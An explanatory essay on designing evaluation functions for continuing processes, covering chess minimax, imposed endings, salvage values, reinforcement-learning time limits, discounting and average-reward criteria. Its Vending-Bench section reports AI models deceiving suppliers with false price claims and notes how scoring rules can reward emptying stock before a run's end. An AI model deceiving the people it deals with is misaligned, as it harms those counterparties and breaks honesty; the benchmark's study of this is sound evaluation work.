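# How to define an evaluation function when outcomes have no final state

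## What an evaluation function does with and without a final state

An evaluation function is a rule that assigns a number to a situation, so that people can compare actions by the situations they lead to. Chess programs and the controllers of robots and power stations use evaluation functions, and economists use something similar when they rank policies by a formula over income, employment and inequality. In chess the number has a clear meaning, because every game ends and a position is good if it leads to a win. Most of what people decide about has no such end. A warehouse owner expects the warehouse to keep running, and a law goes on having effects long after the parliament that passed it has dissolved. In these cases, someone has to decide what the number estimates before anyone can judge how good the estimate is.

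### States, actions and endings

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment that includes everything from the past that still affects the future. In chess, this means more than where the pieces are. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) also included whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which determines whether a player may still castle), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. These details can decide a game. In *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, Hsu (2025) shows an arrangement of pieces in which Black faces checkmate within a few moves if he has lost the right to castle, but gains a great advantage if he still has it.

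An *action* is anything the chooser can do in a state, such as making a legal move in chess or placing an order with a supplier. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule need not be sensible; Shannon's first example was to number the legal moves and always play the first. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well things have gone for the chooser. In chess it comes once, at the end, and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a warehouse it comes every day, as income less costs. A *game tree* is a diagram that starts from the present state and branches for each possible action, then for each possible reply, and so on.

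A *terminal state* is a state after which nothing that matters to the evaluation happens, so anyone can read off its value directly. Whether a state is terminal therefore depends on the evaluation. Checkmate is terminal for a player who cares only about this game, but not for one who also wants to be rested for tomorrow's round. A process with no terminal state is a *continuing process*.

### Working back from finished games

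Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and the game ends as soon as Black replies. After A, Black has one reply that loses (+1 for White) and one that wins (−1). After B, both of Black's replies draw (0).

White works backwards from the end of the game. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so A is worth the smaller of +1 and −1, which is −1. B is worth 0 because both replies lead to 0. White then takes the larger of −1 and 0 and plays B, even though the only win in the tree follows A.

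This procedure, called *minimax*, takes the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where you move, and carries the result back one step at a time. In a longer tree, the two operations alternate for more steps. All four numbers at the ends of the branches were results of finished games, and the values of A and B were copied from them, so White estimated nothing.

Shannon applied the same reasoning to chess as a whole. Chess involves no chance after the players have drawn colours, both players see everything, and every game must end because fifty moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw. Every position therefore belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, each player can force at least a draw, or Black can force a win. A perfect evaluation function would return +1, 0 or −1 respectively, and a player who had it would need to look only one move ahead. Shannon imagined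 that two such players would survey the pieces, and then one would resign or both would agree to a draw before the first move.

Some games have a known perfect evaluation function. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last match wins. The function counts the 1s in each column when the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose if the opponent makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the player about to move can win. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, which have two 1s in each column, so the player to move is losing. Piles of 1, 2 and 4 give 001, 010 and 100, which have a single 1 in each column, so the player to move can win.

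Nobody has such a formula for chess, and working back from the end takes too long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply, and about 10^120 possible forty-move games. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Hsu estimates that computers have become about 10^8 times faster since then, which makes no practical difference. Programmers have, however, tabulated the perfect values of positions near the end of the game, so a program can look them up. Hsu dates the tables for seven-piece endings to 2012, and they take up roughly 150 terabytes.

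### Criterion, value function, evaluation function

Discussions of "the value" of a position tend to blur three things.

The *criterion* is the rule for ranking whole courses of outcomes from better to worse. In chess, a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. Nothing else, such as elegance or the number of pieces left on the board, affects the ranking.

The *value function* gives the true worth of each state under that criterion, assuming that either the best actions or those of a stated policy follow. For chess between perfect players, the value function is Shannon's +1, 0 or −1.

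An *evaluation function* is a score we can compute in practice and use in place of an unknown value function. The familiar example in chess is counting pieces, and Shannon's approximate formula starts with that count.

Suppose White can capture a queen, but doing so lets Black force checkmate. If White captures, a score based on counting pieces rises, but the value of the position becomes −1, a loss for White. The criterion, the result of the game, does not change. White has misestimated the position, and losing the game will reveal the error.

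In *God and Golem, Inc*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished criterion from score by separating the rules of a game from the maxims of good play. A player may be very unsure how to win a game, he wrote, but there is "no doubt whatever as to whether it has been won or lost". He described how a machine can use this certainty to improve its evaluation function. It starts by weighting command of the board, mobility and number of pieces at, say, 9:4:4, and after a run of games it may find that 10:3:2 would have fitted the wins and losses better. The machine can use its record to correct the weights only because the criterion for winning stays fixed.

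The clause about which actions follow matters because a state's value means little unless both the criterion and the policy are specified. In the small tree above, A is worth −1 against an opponent who always finds the best reply. Against a beginner who finds it one time in four, A is worth ¾ × (+1) + ¼ × (−1) = +½ on average, and White should prefer it to the certain draw. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought that most real contests are against fallible opponents. On his account, Nelson's boldness at sea rested on a realistic view of how inexperienced his enemies were, and a plan that assumed perfect opponents would have committed him to a long and indecisive war. Shannon argued similarly that a useful chess score should have many grades because, although every winning position is worth the same to a perfect player, people win more easily with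 an extra queen than with an extra pawn.

### Three situations

A chess game has an end, but it is too far away to search, so the score estimates what the result would be with best play. The rules already determine that result, even though we may never learn whether White can force a win from the opening position. Two programmers who disagree about a middlegame position are disagreeing about what would happen with best play.

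A power grid has no final state, but its operators still largely agree on what they want: supply that meets demand, at low cost, with few failures. The rules of chess define what counts as a win, whereas grid operators have to set their own rule for comparing results over time. A warehouse example shows why. Suppose one stocking policy costs 100 euros a day and another costs 120. Over an endless run of days, both totals are infinite, so choosing the lower total can't separate the policies, even though any manager could easily rank them. Comparing the average cost per day solves this problem. Now suppose a third policy requires spending 50,000 euros on new shelving and then costs 95 euros a day. It has the lowest long-run average, because a single expense averages out to zero over endless days, but it takes 10,000 days, about 27 years, to recover the money compared with the 100-euro policy.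 A rule that gives less weight to later savings (*discounting*) can reject it. Both rules are coherent and prefer 100 euros a day to 120, but they can disagree about the shelving.

Nothing in the warehouse accounts shows which rule is right, so the firm has to adopt one. Once it has, there is a definite answer to how much better it is to start Monday with forty pallets than with ten, and a score can be close to that answer or far from it. The score therefore also approximates something, but people had to define it first.

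People can define the criterion badly. In his 1960 article, Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose automatic control system maximizes output. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The system makes no estimation errors and does well on a clear criterion, but maximum output was never what the owner wanted. A better evaluation function for the same criterion would only have ruined him faster. And because a factory has no final state, there is no built-in point at which someone compares the result with the purpose.

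In moral choice, the criterion itself is in dispute. In *The Moral First Aid Manual*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1986) argued that people who try to choose the action with the best consequences lack the definitive result from which designers of chess programs can calculate backwards. As he put it, "there is no checkmate in life". His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Seven years later, he thought nobody could say whether it was good or bad that the accident had happened, and he doubted that waiting any particular length of time would settle the question.

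The example contains two separate difficulties. We don't know what the accident led to, and we have no agreed rule for weighing its effects. Even with a complete record of the five centuries after 1979, and a second record of how they would have gone without the accident, two readers could still disagree about which history is better. One might count a death in 2400 exactly as much as a death in 1980 while the other does not, or one might look only at the sum of well-being while the other cares how evenly it is distributed.

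The warehouse has no checkmate either, yet its manager can choose between stocking policies without much difficulty. The lack of a final state therefore doesn't explain by itself why moral choice is hard. Moral choice also lacks a tested model of what actions lead to and an accepted criterion for judging outcomes. Dennett notes the lack of an accepted criterion when he observes that no ethical theory enjoys the near-universal acceptance of astronomy or meteorology. The weather never reaches a final state, but forecasters share a theory of the atmosphere and can check each day's forecast against the weather that follows.

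In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener illustrates activity without any criterion with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops wander about the field and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Winning such a game has no meaning, and no player can learn to play it better. Ethics is in a better state, since almost everyone ranks a future with one fewer famine above an otherwise identical future. The dispute between rival criteria does no harm to comparisons on which they all agree, but whoever builds the evaluation function takes a side wherever they disagree. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, likens economists' welfare formulas to the score in a chess program. A critic can object to such a formula on two separate grounds: that its weights predict badly, or that it predicts the wrong thing. Evidence bears on the first objection, but the second requires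 an argument about what is worth wanting.

### The order of decisions

The designer of an evaluation function has five decisions to make, and each relies on the ones before it.

1. Does the process end, and if it does not, should the designer treat it as though it did?
2. What counts as a payoff at each step, and how do the payoffs of a whole course of events combine into a verdict? This fixes the criterion.
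3. How many steps ahead should the chooser work out consequences explicitly? This is *lookahead*, and the number of steps is its *horizon*.
4. What score should a *leaf* get, a state at which lookahead stops?
5. How can anyone tell whether the scores are any good?

People often begin with the fourth decision because it is the most concrete. They list measurable things that seem good, assign weights, and start comparing options. This can work for a chess programmer, because the rules of chess already settle the first two decisions and playing another hundred games will expose poor weights. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory also began with something easy to count, the factory's output, and asked what it was for only after the warehouse was full.

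## Deciding whether to impose an end

The rules of chess force every game to end. Without a rule on draws, two players with a king and a rook each could move back and forth forever. Article 9 of the International Chess Federation's (FIDE) laws, in the edition applied since January 2023, prevents this. A player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If nobody claims a draw, the game is drawn automatically once the same position has appeared five times, or once each side has made 75 such moves, unless the last one gives checkmate.

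The automatic limits make chess finite, since two players who never claimed a draw could otherwise play forever. A game can contain at most 30 captures, one for each piece other than the kings, and at most 96 pawn moves, because each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times. At most 75 moves a side can lead up to each of these 126 events, and at most 75 more can follow the last one, so no game can exceed 127 × 75 = 9,525 moves a side.

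People chose these numbers and have disagreed about them. In *The Saving 75-move rule*, a paper for chess arbiters, Hashemi (2023) explains that the 50-move rule exists to stop someone from playing on indefinitely in a position nobody can win. Ruy López set the limit at 50 moves in his 1561 book. Pietro Carrera favored 24 a few decades later, and La Bourdonnais argued for 60 in the nineteenth century. The 75-move rule dates from about 2014.

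The limit usually stops a game in which neither side was making progress, but sometimes it changes the result. The endgame tables include positions in which White can force checkmate, but only by playing more than fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Such a position is worth +1 without the rule, but 0 with it if the opponent claims the draw. The perfect evaluation function for chess therefore depends on whether the rule applies, and it needs the move count that Shannon included in the state only when the rule does apply. Imposing an end on any process usually requires adding a similar count, or a clock, to the state.

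### A known last round

An imposed end alters only a small share of positions in chess, but it can alter play in every round of the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two traders exchange goods once a week, and each decides separately whether to send good quality (cooperate) or rubbish (defect). If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In any single week, a trader earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects.

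Suppose the traders know they will trade for exactly ten weeks. In week ten, cooperating can't earn them anything later, so both defect. In week nine, both know they will defect in week ten whatever they do now, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to week one. Each trader ends up with a total of 10, whereas cooperating throughout would have given each of them 30. The argument also holds for a thousand weeks, so moving the end further away doesn't bring the result any closer to that of an endless relationship.

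Now suppose that after every week there is a probability p that the trading continues, and that each trader cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − p). A trader who defects today gets 5 now and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, that is, when p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

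At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. The expected length of the relationship is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 weeks, exactly as long as the fixed arrangement in which cooperation collapsed. What matters is whether there is a week that both traders know to be the last. The threat of permanent defection is credible, because once both are defecting neither gains by cooperating alone. (A reader can also treat p as a weight on later payoffs, which makes the sum a discounted total.)

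A p above 0.5 makes cooperation stable but does not guarantee it, since two traders who always defect also have no reason to change. The collapse in the ten-week case requires each trader to be sure that the other will follow the reasoning back to week one. A trader who expects her partner to cooperate in return through week eight does best by cooperating through week seven and defecting in week eight. So traders who doubt that the other will follow the reasoning that far may cooperate for most of a finite game.

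Adding an end to a model for convenience can distort its results. If an analyst models a fishing treaty and stops the model in 2050 because the data end then, the simulated governments may cheat from the first year. The analyst could easily mistake this for a finding about treaties when the stopping date caused it.

### End effects and salvage value

A single decision-maker with nobody to cheat faces a related problem. Suppose the manager of the warehouse from the previous section asks a computer for the cheapest plan for the next 90 days. Because deliveries take five days, the plan will place no orders after day 85. It will also let the shelves empty by day 90 and skip any maintenance whose benefits come later. These decisions, called *end effects*, are correct for a firm that closes on day 90 and can sell nothing it owns, but they are mistakes for a firm that opens again on day 91.

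The usual remedy is a *salvage value*, a number the planner adds to the total for whatever is left when the plan stops. Suppose servicing the forklifts costs 400 euros on day 80 and prevents a repair of 1,500 euros on day 100. In a 90-day plan with no salvage value, the service is a loss of 400 euros. If the planner counts the serviced forklifts as worth 1,500 euros more on day 90 than unserviced ones, the service becomes a gain of 1,100 euros and the planner includes it.

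At least when the criterion adds payoffs up, the salvage value of each possible day-90 state should exactly equal its worth to the continuing business, which is the best total achievable from that state onwards. The best total from today equals the payoffs up to day 90 plus that worth, so the 90-day plan contains the same actions as an endless plan would over those days. Control engineers call the salvage value a *terminal cost*.

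The true worth of a state on day 90 is a value function, and a planner who already knew it would have little need for the plan. In practice, firms use a substitute such as the purchase price. This works well for a pallet that would sell next week, because having it on the shelf saves the firm from buying another, but badly for the five-hundredth pallet of a product that sells ten pallets a year.

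### Net worth or cash: Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test of AI systems, shows how the choice of salvage value affects a score. In the test, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, while a small economic model calculates how many customers buy. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the language model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

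Vending-Bench's main score is *net worth*: cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at the wholesale price, which serves as their salvage value. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on this score, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and a person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But the person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on cash alone.

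Backlund and Petersson looked more closely at the two leading models and found that only one of the models' ten runs finished with more cash than the $500 it started with. A different run had the highest net worth. In that run, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its storeroom, and the storeroom filled up, which Backlund and Petersson call a degree of mismanagement. The score valued every can at its purchase price, however long it would take to sell, so the surplus counted in full.

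In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs changed both when a run ends and how it is scored. Each run now lasts one simulated year, and only the bank balance on the last day counts. The instructions to the model include the sentence "Unrealized potential profits do not count towards your balance." Andon Labs did this to specify exactly what models should optimize. The new score is hard to inflate with unsold stock, but it sets the salvage value of that stock to zero. To maximize its score, a model should stop ordering once deliveries would arrive too late to sell and empty the shelves by day 365, which would leave a real owner with nothing to sell the next day.

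The latest results that Andon Labs itself describes in detail are in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* and date from 24 September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still has the highest average balance, $15,515. Of the three models Andon Labs had just added, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

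*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a 15 November post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives a newer ranking in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

Claude Opus 5 finished $645 ahead of Grok 4.7, so counting a few hundred dollars' worth of unsold drinks in one storeroom could close much of that gap. Leftover stock could not explain the gap between these models and skilled human play. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the test by the research group Epoch AI, includes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year.

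The prisoner's dilemma suggests another possible end effect, since a model that knows the closing date has less and less reason to keep its suppliers' trust. Andon Labs caught all three new models deceiving suppliers, but its examples include false price claims on days 6, 200 and 303. They look like a habit that the scoring never penalized, and they show no sign of a change near the end. The bank balance can't show whether the closing date caused the deception. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

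### When a learner mistakes a time limit for an end

Recording an end incorrectly can do further damage when a program learns its evaluation function from experience. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually improves its estimates of how much reward will follow from each state. Researchers often stop a simulation after a fixed number of steps and restart it so that the program sees a variety of situations. They need to distinguish *termination*, when the process is over, from *truncation*, when they stop the simulation although the process could have continued.

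*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) analyses what happens when a program confuses a time limit imposed for training with a real end to the task. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and could stay upright for ever. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each later reward counts for 99 percent of the one before, so being upright is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A common learning method compares its estimate of a state's value with the current reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state. Here that sum is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so a correct estimate doesn't change.

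Now suppose the simulation times out and the software records this as a true end. The next state then counts for zero, so the program learns from that step that being upright is worth 1, although a moment earlier, with the robot in the same condition, it learned that being upright was worth 100. If the program can't see the clock and time-outs come every 100 steps, it averages one false value with every 99 ordinary ones. Its estimate V settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, at about 50, so the time limit halves the estimated value of standing up.

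How to handle a time limit depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the task continues after the simulation stops, the program should still add its own estimate of the next state's value, which serves as a salvage value. If the time limit is part of the task, as in a contest for the most reward in 100 steps, the state should include the time remaining, just as a chess state includes the move counter. Being upright is then correctly worth 1 with one step left and about 63 with 100 steps left. If the robot falls and can never get up, its future reward is zero, and a program that treated the fall as a time-out would wrongly credit it with later rewards.

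Experiments confirm that an imposed end can teach different behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained programs to control simulated walking robots and play Atari video games. In the usual version of the walking tasks, a fall ends the episode, so the robot can earn no further reward. In the continuing version, a robot that fell lost 10 points, returned to its starting position and could go on earning reward. Programs trained on the continuing version did better on it than programs trained on separate episodes. They took actions that earned more reward but led to more frequent restarts, whereas training on separate episodes had made falling seem worse than it was.

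Wan and colleagues also found that the learning programs did considerably worse in several tasks when they removed every restart from the simulations. A simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand up stayed stuck in a low position because the program explored too little to find a way out. Restarts at random moments, with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 at each step, freed it. So restarts can help a program learn, provided that the rewards after a restart still count.

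### Testing whether a cut-off is harmless

Imposing an end is safest when the options leave the same state behind. If two stocking policies both end the quarter with forty pallets, the same machines in the same condition and equally satisfied customers, everything after that day is equal, so the manager can compare the quarter's costs alone without forecasting later years.

If the options lead to different states at the cutoff, an analyst can sometimes limit how much what happens afterwards could matter. Suppose two plans never differ by more than 1 in any single step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. After 500 steps, the remaining discounted difference is at most 0.99^500 × 100, or about 0.66. A plan whose discounted total is ahead by 2 at that point will stay ahead whatever happens later. Without discounting, the analyst has no such guarantee, because a small difference that lasts forever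 can outgrow any lead.

An analyst can also move the end and see whether the recommended first action changes. If it doesn't, that is good evidence that the choice of end doesn't matter, but the result can mislead if every date tried is too early. The shelving in the previous section paid for itself only after 10,000 days, so it looks like a bad investment if the calculation stops after 2,000 or 4,000 days and a good one if it stops after 20,000. It therefore helps to estimate when the slowest benefit arrives before choosing which dates to try. The analyst can vary the salvage value just as easily. If a plan wins both when leftover stock is worth nothing and when it is worth its full purchase price, the manager doesn't need to settle on the correct figure.

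None of these calculations is enough when the people in the process can anticipate the end. The analyst should also check whether they behave differently as the date approaches, for example by letting stock run down, postponing repairs or breaking agreements. The analyst should also try replacing the fixed date with a small chance of ending at each step.

A government might compare two containers for radioactive waste over a period of thirty years. One lasts forty years, and the other costs more but lasts a thousand. Neither leaks within the period, so the cheaper one scores better, and extending the period to thirty-five years doesn't change that. The analysts could correct the result by assigning a salvage value to the 970 years of life left in the more expensive container, but to set that value they would have to decide how much weight to give contamination in year 41 and in year 900.

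## Adding up an endless series of outcomes

To compare the two waste containers, the analysts need a rule for combining a payoff in year 41 with a payoff in year 900. If they set no final year, the rule has to work on an endless list of payoffs. Simply adding the payoffs couldn't even distinguish between the warehouse's two stocking policies.

Option P pays 10 now and nothing afterwards. Option Q pays 1 in every period, starting now. Option R pays nothing for five periods and then 2 in every period for ever. P's total is 10. Q and R both have infinite totals, so they tie, although R pays twice as much as Q in every period after the fifth. Q also ties with a version of itself that pays an extra 1,000 at the start. Some series have no total at all. With payments of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

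Stopping the sum early makes the totals finite, but the ranking then depends on where the sum stops. After nine periods, P leads with 10, while Q has 9 and R has 8. After ten periods, all three have 10. After eleven, R leads with 12, and it stays ahead from then on. That lasting lead is a reason to rank R first, a kind of comparison economists call *overtaking*. But overtaking gives only a ranking, and an evaluation function must assign a number to each state.

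### The discounted total

The usual way to get a finite number is to multiply each payoff by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the payoff now, r₁ the payoff one step later, and so on. If no payoff is larger than M, the total can't exceed M/(1 − γ). P is worth 10 whatever γ is, Q is worth 1/(1 − γ), and R is worth 2γ⁵/(1 − γ).

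| γ | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.88 | 10 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 190 |

R passes Q when γ is about 0.87 and passes P when γ is about 0.89, and it ranks first at every higher γ. Q never ranks first, because it only catches up with P at 0.9, where R is already ahead of both.

The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the weights. It is 5 steps at γ = 0.8, 20 steps at 0.95 and 100 steps at 0.99. Roughly a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so it is not a cut-off. When γ is 0.8, all of R's payments fall in that last third, which is why R does so badly there. Much further out, the weights become tiny. At γ = 0.99, a loss of one million that arrives after 2,000 steps counts for about 0.002 today, so a planner following the criterion would refuse to spend even 0.01 to prevent it.

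Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, make the same point about learning programs, which fail to optimize for behaviour that takes longer than the effective horizon. Their example is Swimmer, a simulated robot that has to move forward as fast as it can. A widely used learning algorithm does poorly on it at the default γ of 0.99. It can solve the task after careful tuning, but success depends heavily on the exact γ.

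A discounted total also equals the expected undiscounted total of a process that may stop, like the trading that continued each week with probability p. Here γ corresponds to p, and γᵗ is the chance that the process lasts until step t. At γ = 0.8, R has a 33 percent chance of lasting long enough to pay anything. If it does, it makes five payments of 2 on average, so its expected total is 0.33 × 10, the 3.3 in the table. Under this interpretation, someone can estimate γ, for example from how often similar firms close. The two totals are equal only on average, so a person who dislikes risk may not treat the two processes alike. The interpretation also assumes that the chooser's actions don't affect the chance of ending. If maintenance makes a breakdown less likely, the model should include the breakdown as a separate state.

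The discount factor γ applies per step, so a γ of 0.95 per day is equivalent to about 0.998 per hour. An engineer who shortens the step without changing γ makes the controller discount future payoffs far more heavily. Discounting guarantees a finite total only if payoffs don't grow too fast. If they grow by 5 percent a step and γ is 0.96, each weighted payoff is 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008 times the one before, and the total is infinite despite the discounting.

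### Why the weights shrink by a constant factor

Many choices of weights would make an endless sum finite, so the constant factor needs a justification. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* argues that calling impatience "just a preference" doesn't explain why it is so regular. The economist Tjalling Koopmans offered a justification in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He started from postulates that don't mention impatience and proved that they imply it, at least for broad classes of endless consumption programmes.

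The main postulates include *continuity*, which means that small changes in the outcomes change a programme's score only slightly. *Sensitivity* means that what happens in the first period can affect the score. *Stationarity* means that if two programmes start with the same outcome, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change their ranking. *Independence* means that the ranking of outcomes in one period doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

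With a strong enough form of independence, the score is a weighted sum, w₀u(x₀) + w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + …, where u measures how good each period's outcome is. Stationarity then requires the relative weights to stay the same when every outcome moves by one period, so w₁/w₀ = w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂, and so on. This ratio, γ, must be less than 1 for a programme with u = 1 in every period to have a finite score. The weighted sum is then the discounted total.

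The postulates do not determine the size of γ. A planner with γ = 0.8 and one with γ = 0.999 both satisfy them, although the first picks P and the second picks R. The postulates also do not settle whether it is acceptable to count later payoffs for less when those payoffs go to other people. They do show that anyone who rejects discounting must give up either one of the postulates or the requirement that every programme have a score.

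A constant factor also keeps plans *consistent*, meaning that a plan made today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out, provided nothing unexpected has happened. A weight of 1/(1 + d) for a delay of d days can break this consistency. Today, a payment of 15 in eleven days is worth 15/12 = 1.25, and a payment of 10 in ten days is worth 10/11 = 0.91, so the chooser plans to wait for the 15. On day ten, the 10 is available at once and worth 10, while the 15 is a day away and worth 7.5, so the chooser abandons the plan and takes the 10. With γ = 0.8, the chooser prefers to wait on both dates, because the comparison always reduces to 15 × 0.8 against 10.

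If the ratio between the weights of one day and the next is different at a delay of ten days from what it is now, somebody can pick two payoffs whose ratio lies between the two, and the chooser will rank them one way in advance and the other way on the day. To rule out every such reversal, the ratio has to be the same at every delay, which makes the weight γᵈ. This assumes that the weights depend only on the delay. Weights attached to calendar dates can also be consistent, but then the value of a state depends on the date. The weights 1/(1 + d) have a second problem in an endless process, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so Q's total is infinite under them too.

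### The long-run average and the bias

A planner who can find no reason for any particular γ may prefer to average:

g = the limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1})/T as T grows.

P has a long-run average of 0, Q of 1 and R of 2. R comes first without anyone choosing a discount factor.

The limit doesn't exist for every series. If a process gives a reward of 1 for one period, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3. In a process with finitely many states, a policy that always acts the same way in the same state avoids this problem. The average can still depend on where the process starts, since some states may be impossible to leave. Theorists therefore often assume that the process is *communicating*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The best achievable average is then the same from every starting state.

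The main defect of the average is that nothing in a finite stretch of time affects it, which is why the warehouse's shelving looked free. P therefore ties with an option that never yields any reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) describes the criterion as covering only steady-state behaviour. In Koopmans's terms, the criterion violates sensitivity.

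The average can also jump when a policy changes slightly. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever. If it instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of breaking down permanently, it will eventually break down and earn nothing from then on, so its average falls from 1 to 0. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value falls only from 100 to about 99. Using the average therefore means treating the process as literally endless. If every option will eventually end, all of them may have an average of 0, and the expected total is more informative.

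The *bias*, or *differential value*, brings the finite stretches back in. It adds up how far each payoff lies above or below the long-run average:

h = expected value of (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …

P's bias is 10, because its first payment is 10 above its average of 0. Q's is 0. R falls 2 short of its average in each of the first five periods, so its bias is −10. If the running sum of these differences keeps oscillating, mathematicians take the average of the running sums. A planner compares averages first and uses the bias only to break ties, so P comes last here despite having the highest bias. A version of R that paid nothing for just one period would beat R, with the same average and a bias of −2.

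Under the average criterion, the bias also serves as the value function. Consider a machine that earns 10 on a day when it works and has a one in four chance of being broken the next morning. A broken machine costs 15 that day and always works again the day after. In the long run it works four days out of five, so the average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, whichever condition it starts in. But an owner who starts with a broken machine gets −15 on the first day, 20 below average, and from then on is in the same position as an owner who starts with a working one. The bias of "working" is therefore 20 higher than the bias of "broken", so an overnight repair is worth at most 20. At a price of 18, always repairing overnight raises the average to 10 − 0.25 × 18 = 5.5, while at 20 the average stays at 5.

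For γ close to 1, the discounted value is approximately g/(1 − γ) + h, where g is the average and h is the bias. At γ = 0.99, R is worth about 200 − 10 = 190, as in the table. The average dominates because it is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), and the bias determines the ranking of options with equal averages.

### Best for every discount factor close to 1

The mathematician David Blackwell turned that relation into a criterion. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if there is a threshold below 1 such that the policy has the highest discounted value from every state for every γ between the threshold and 1. R is Blackwell-optimal among the three options, with a threshold of about 0.89. A planner who believes γ should be high doesn't need to decide between 0.95 and 0.999, because R has the highest value at both.

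Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the best long-run average, but not every policy with the best average is Blackwell optimal, because many policies can tie on the average. Blackwell optimality can also separate options that tie on both average and bias. For example, receiving 1 now and losing 1 in the next period has an average of 0 and a bias of 0, just like doing nothing. Its discounted value is 1 − γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so it ranks above doing nothing.

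Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The difference between two policies' discounted values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For R and P it is (2γ⁵ + 10γ − 10)/(1 − γ). Unless such a ratio is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many points, so the order of the two policies stays the same above some γ < 1. Because there are finitely many policies and states, one such threshold works for all of them, and the whole ranking is fixed above it. With infinitely many options the argument fails, and there may be no best policy, for instance when waiting one step longer is always better.

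We can know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a small example with three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives 0, then 6, then −8. The third gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first action is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, except that the third ties with it at exactly 3/4. They also prove that a problem with only two policies can be built so that the better policy changes any even number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A planner who gets the same recommendation at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore has some evidence, but not proof, that γ doesn't matter.

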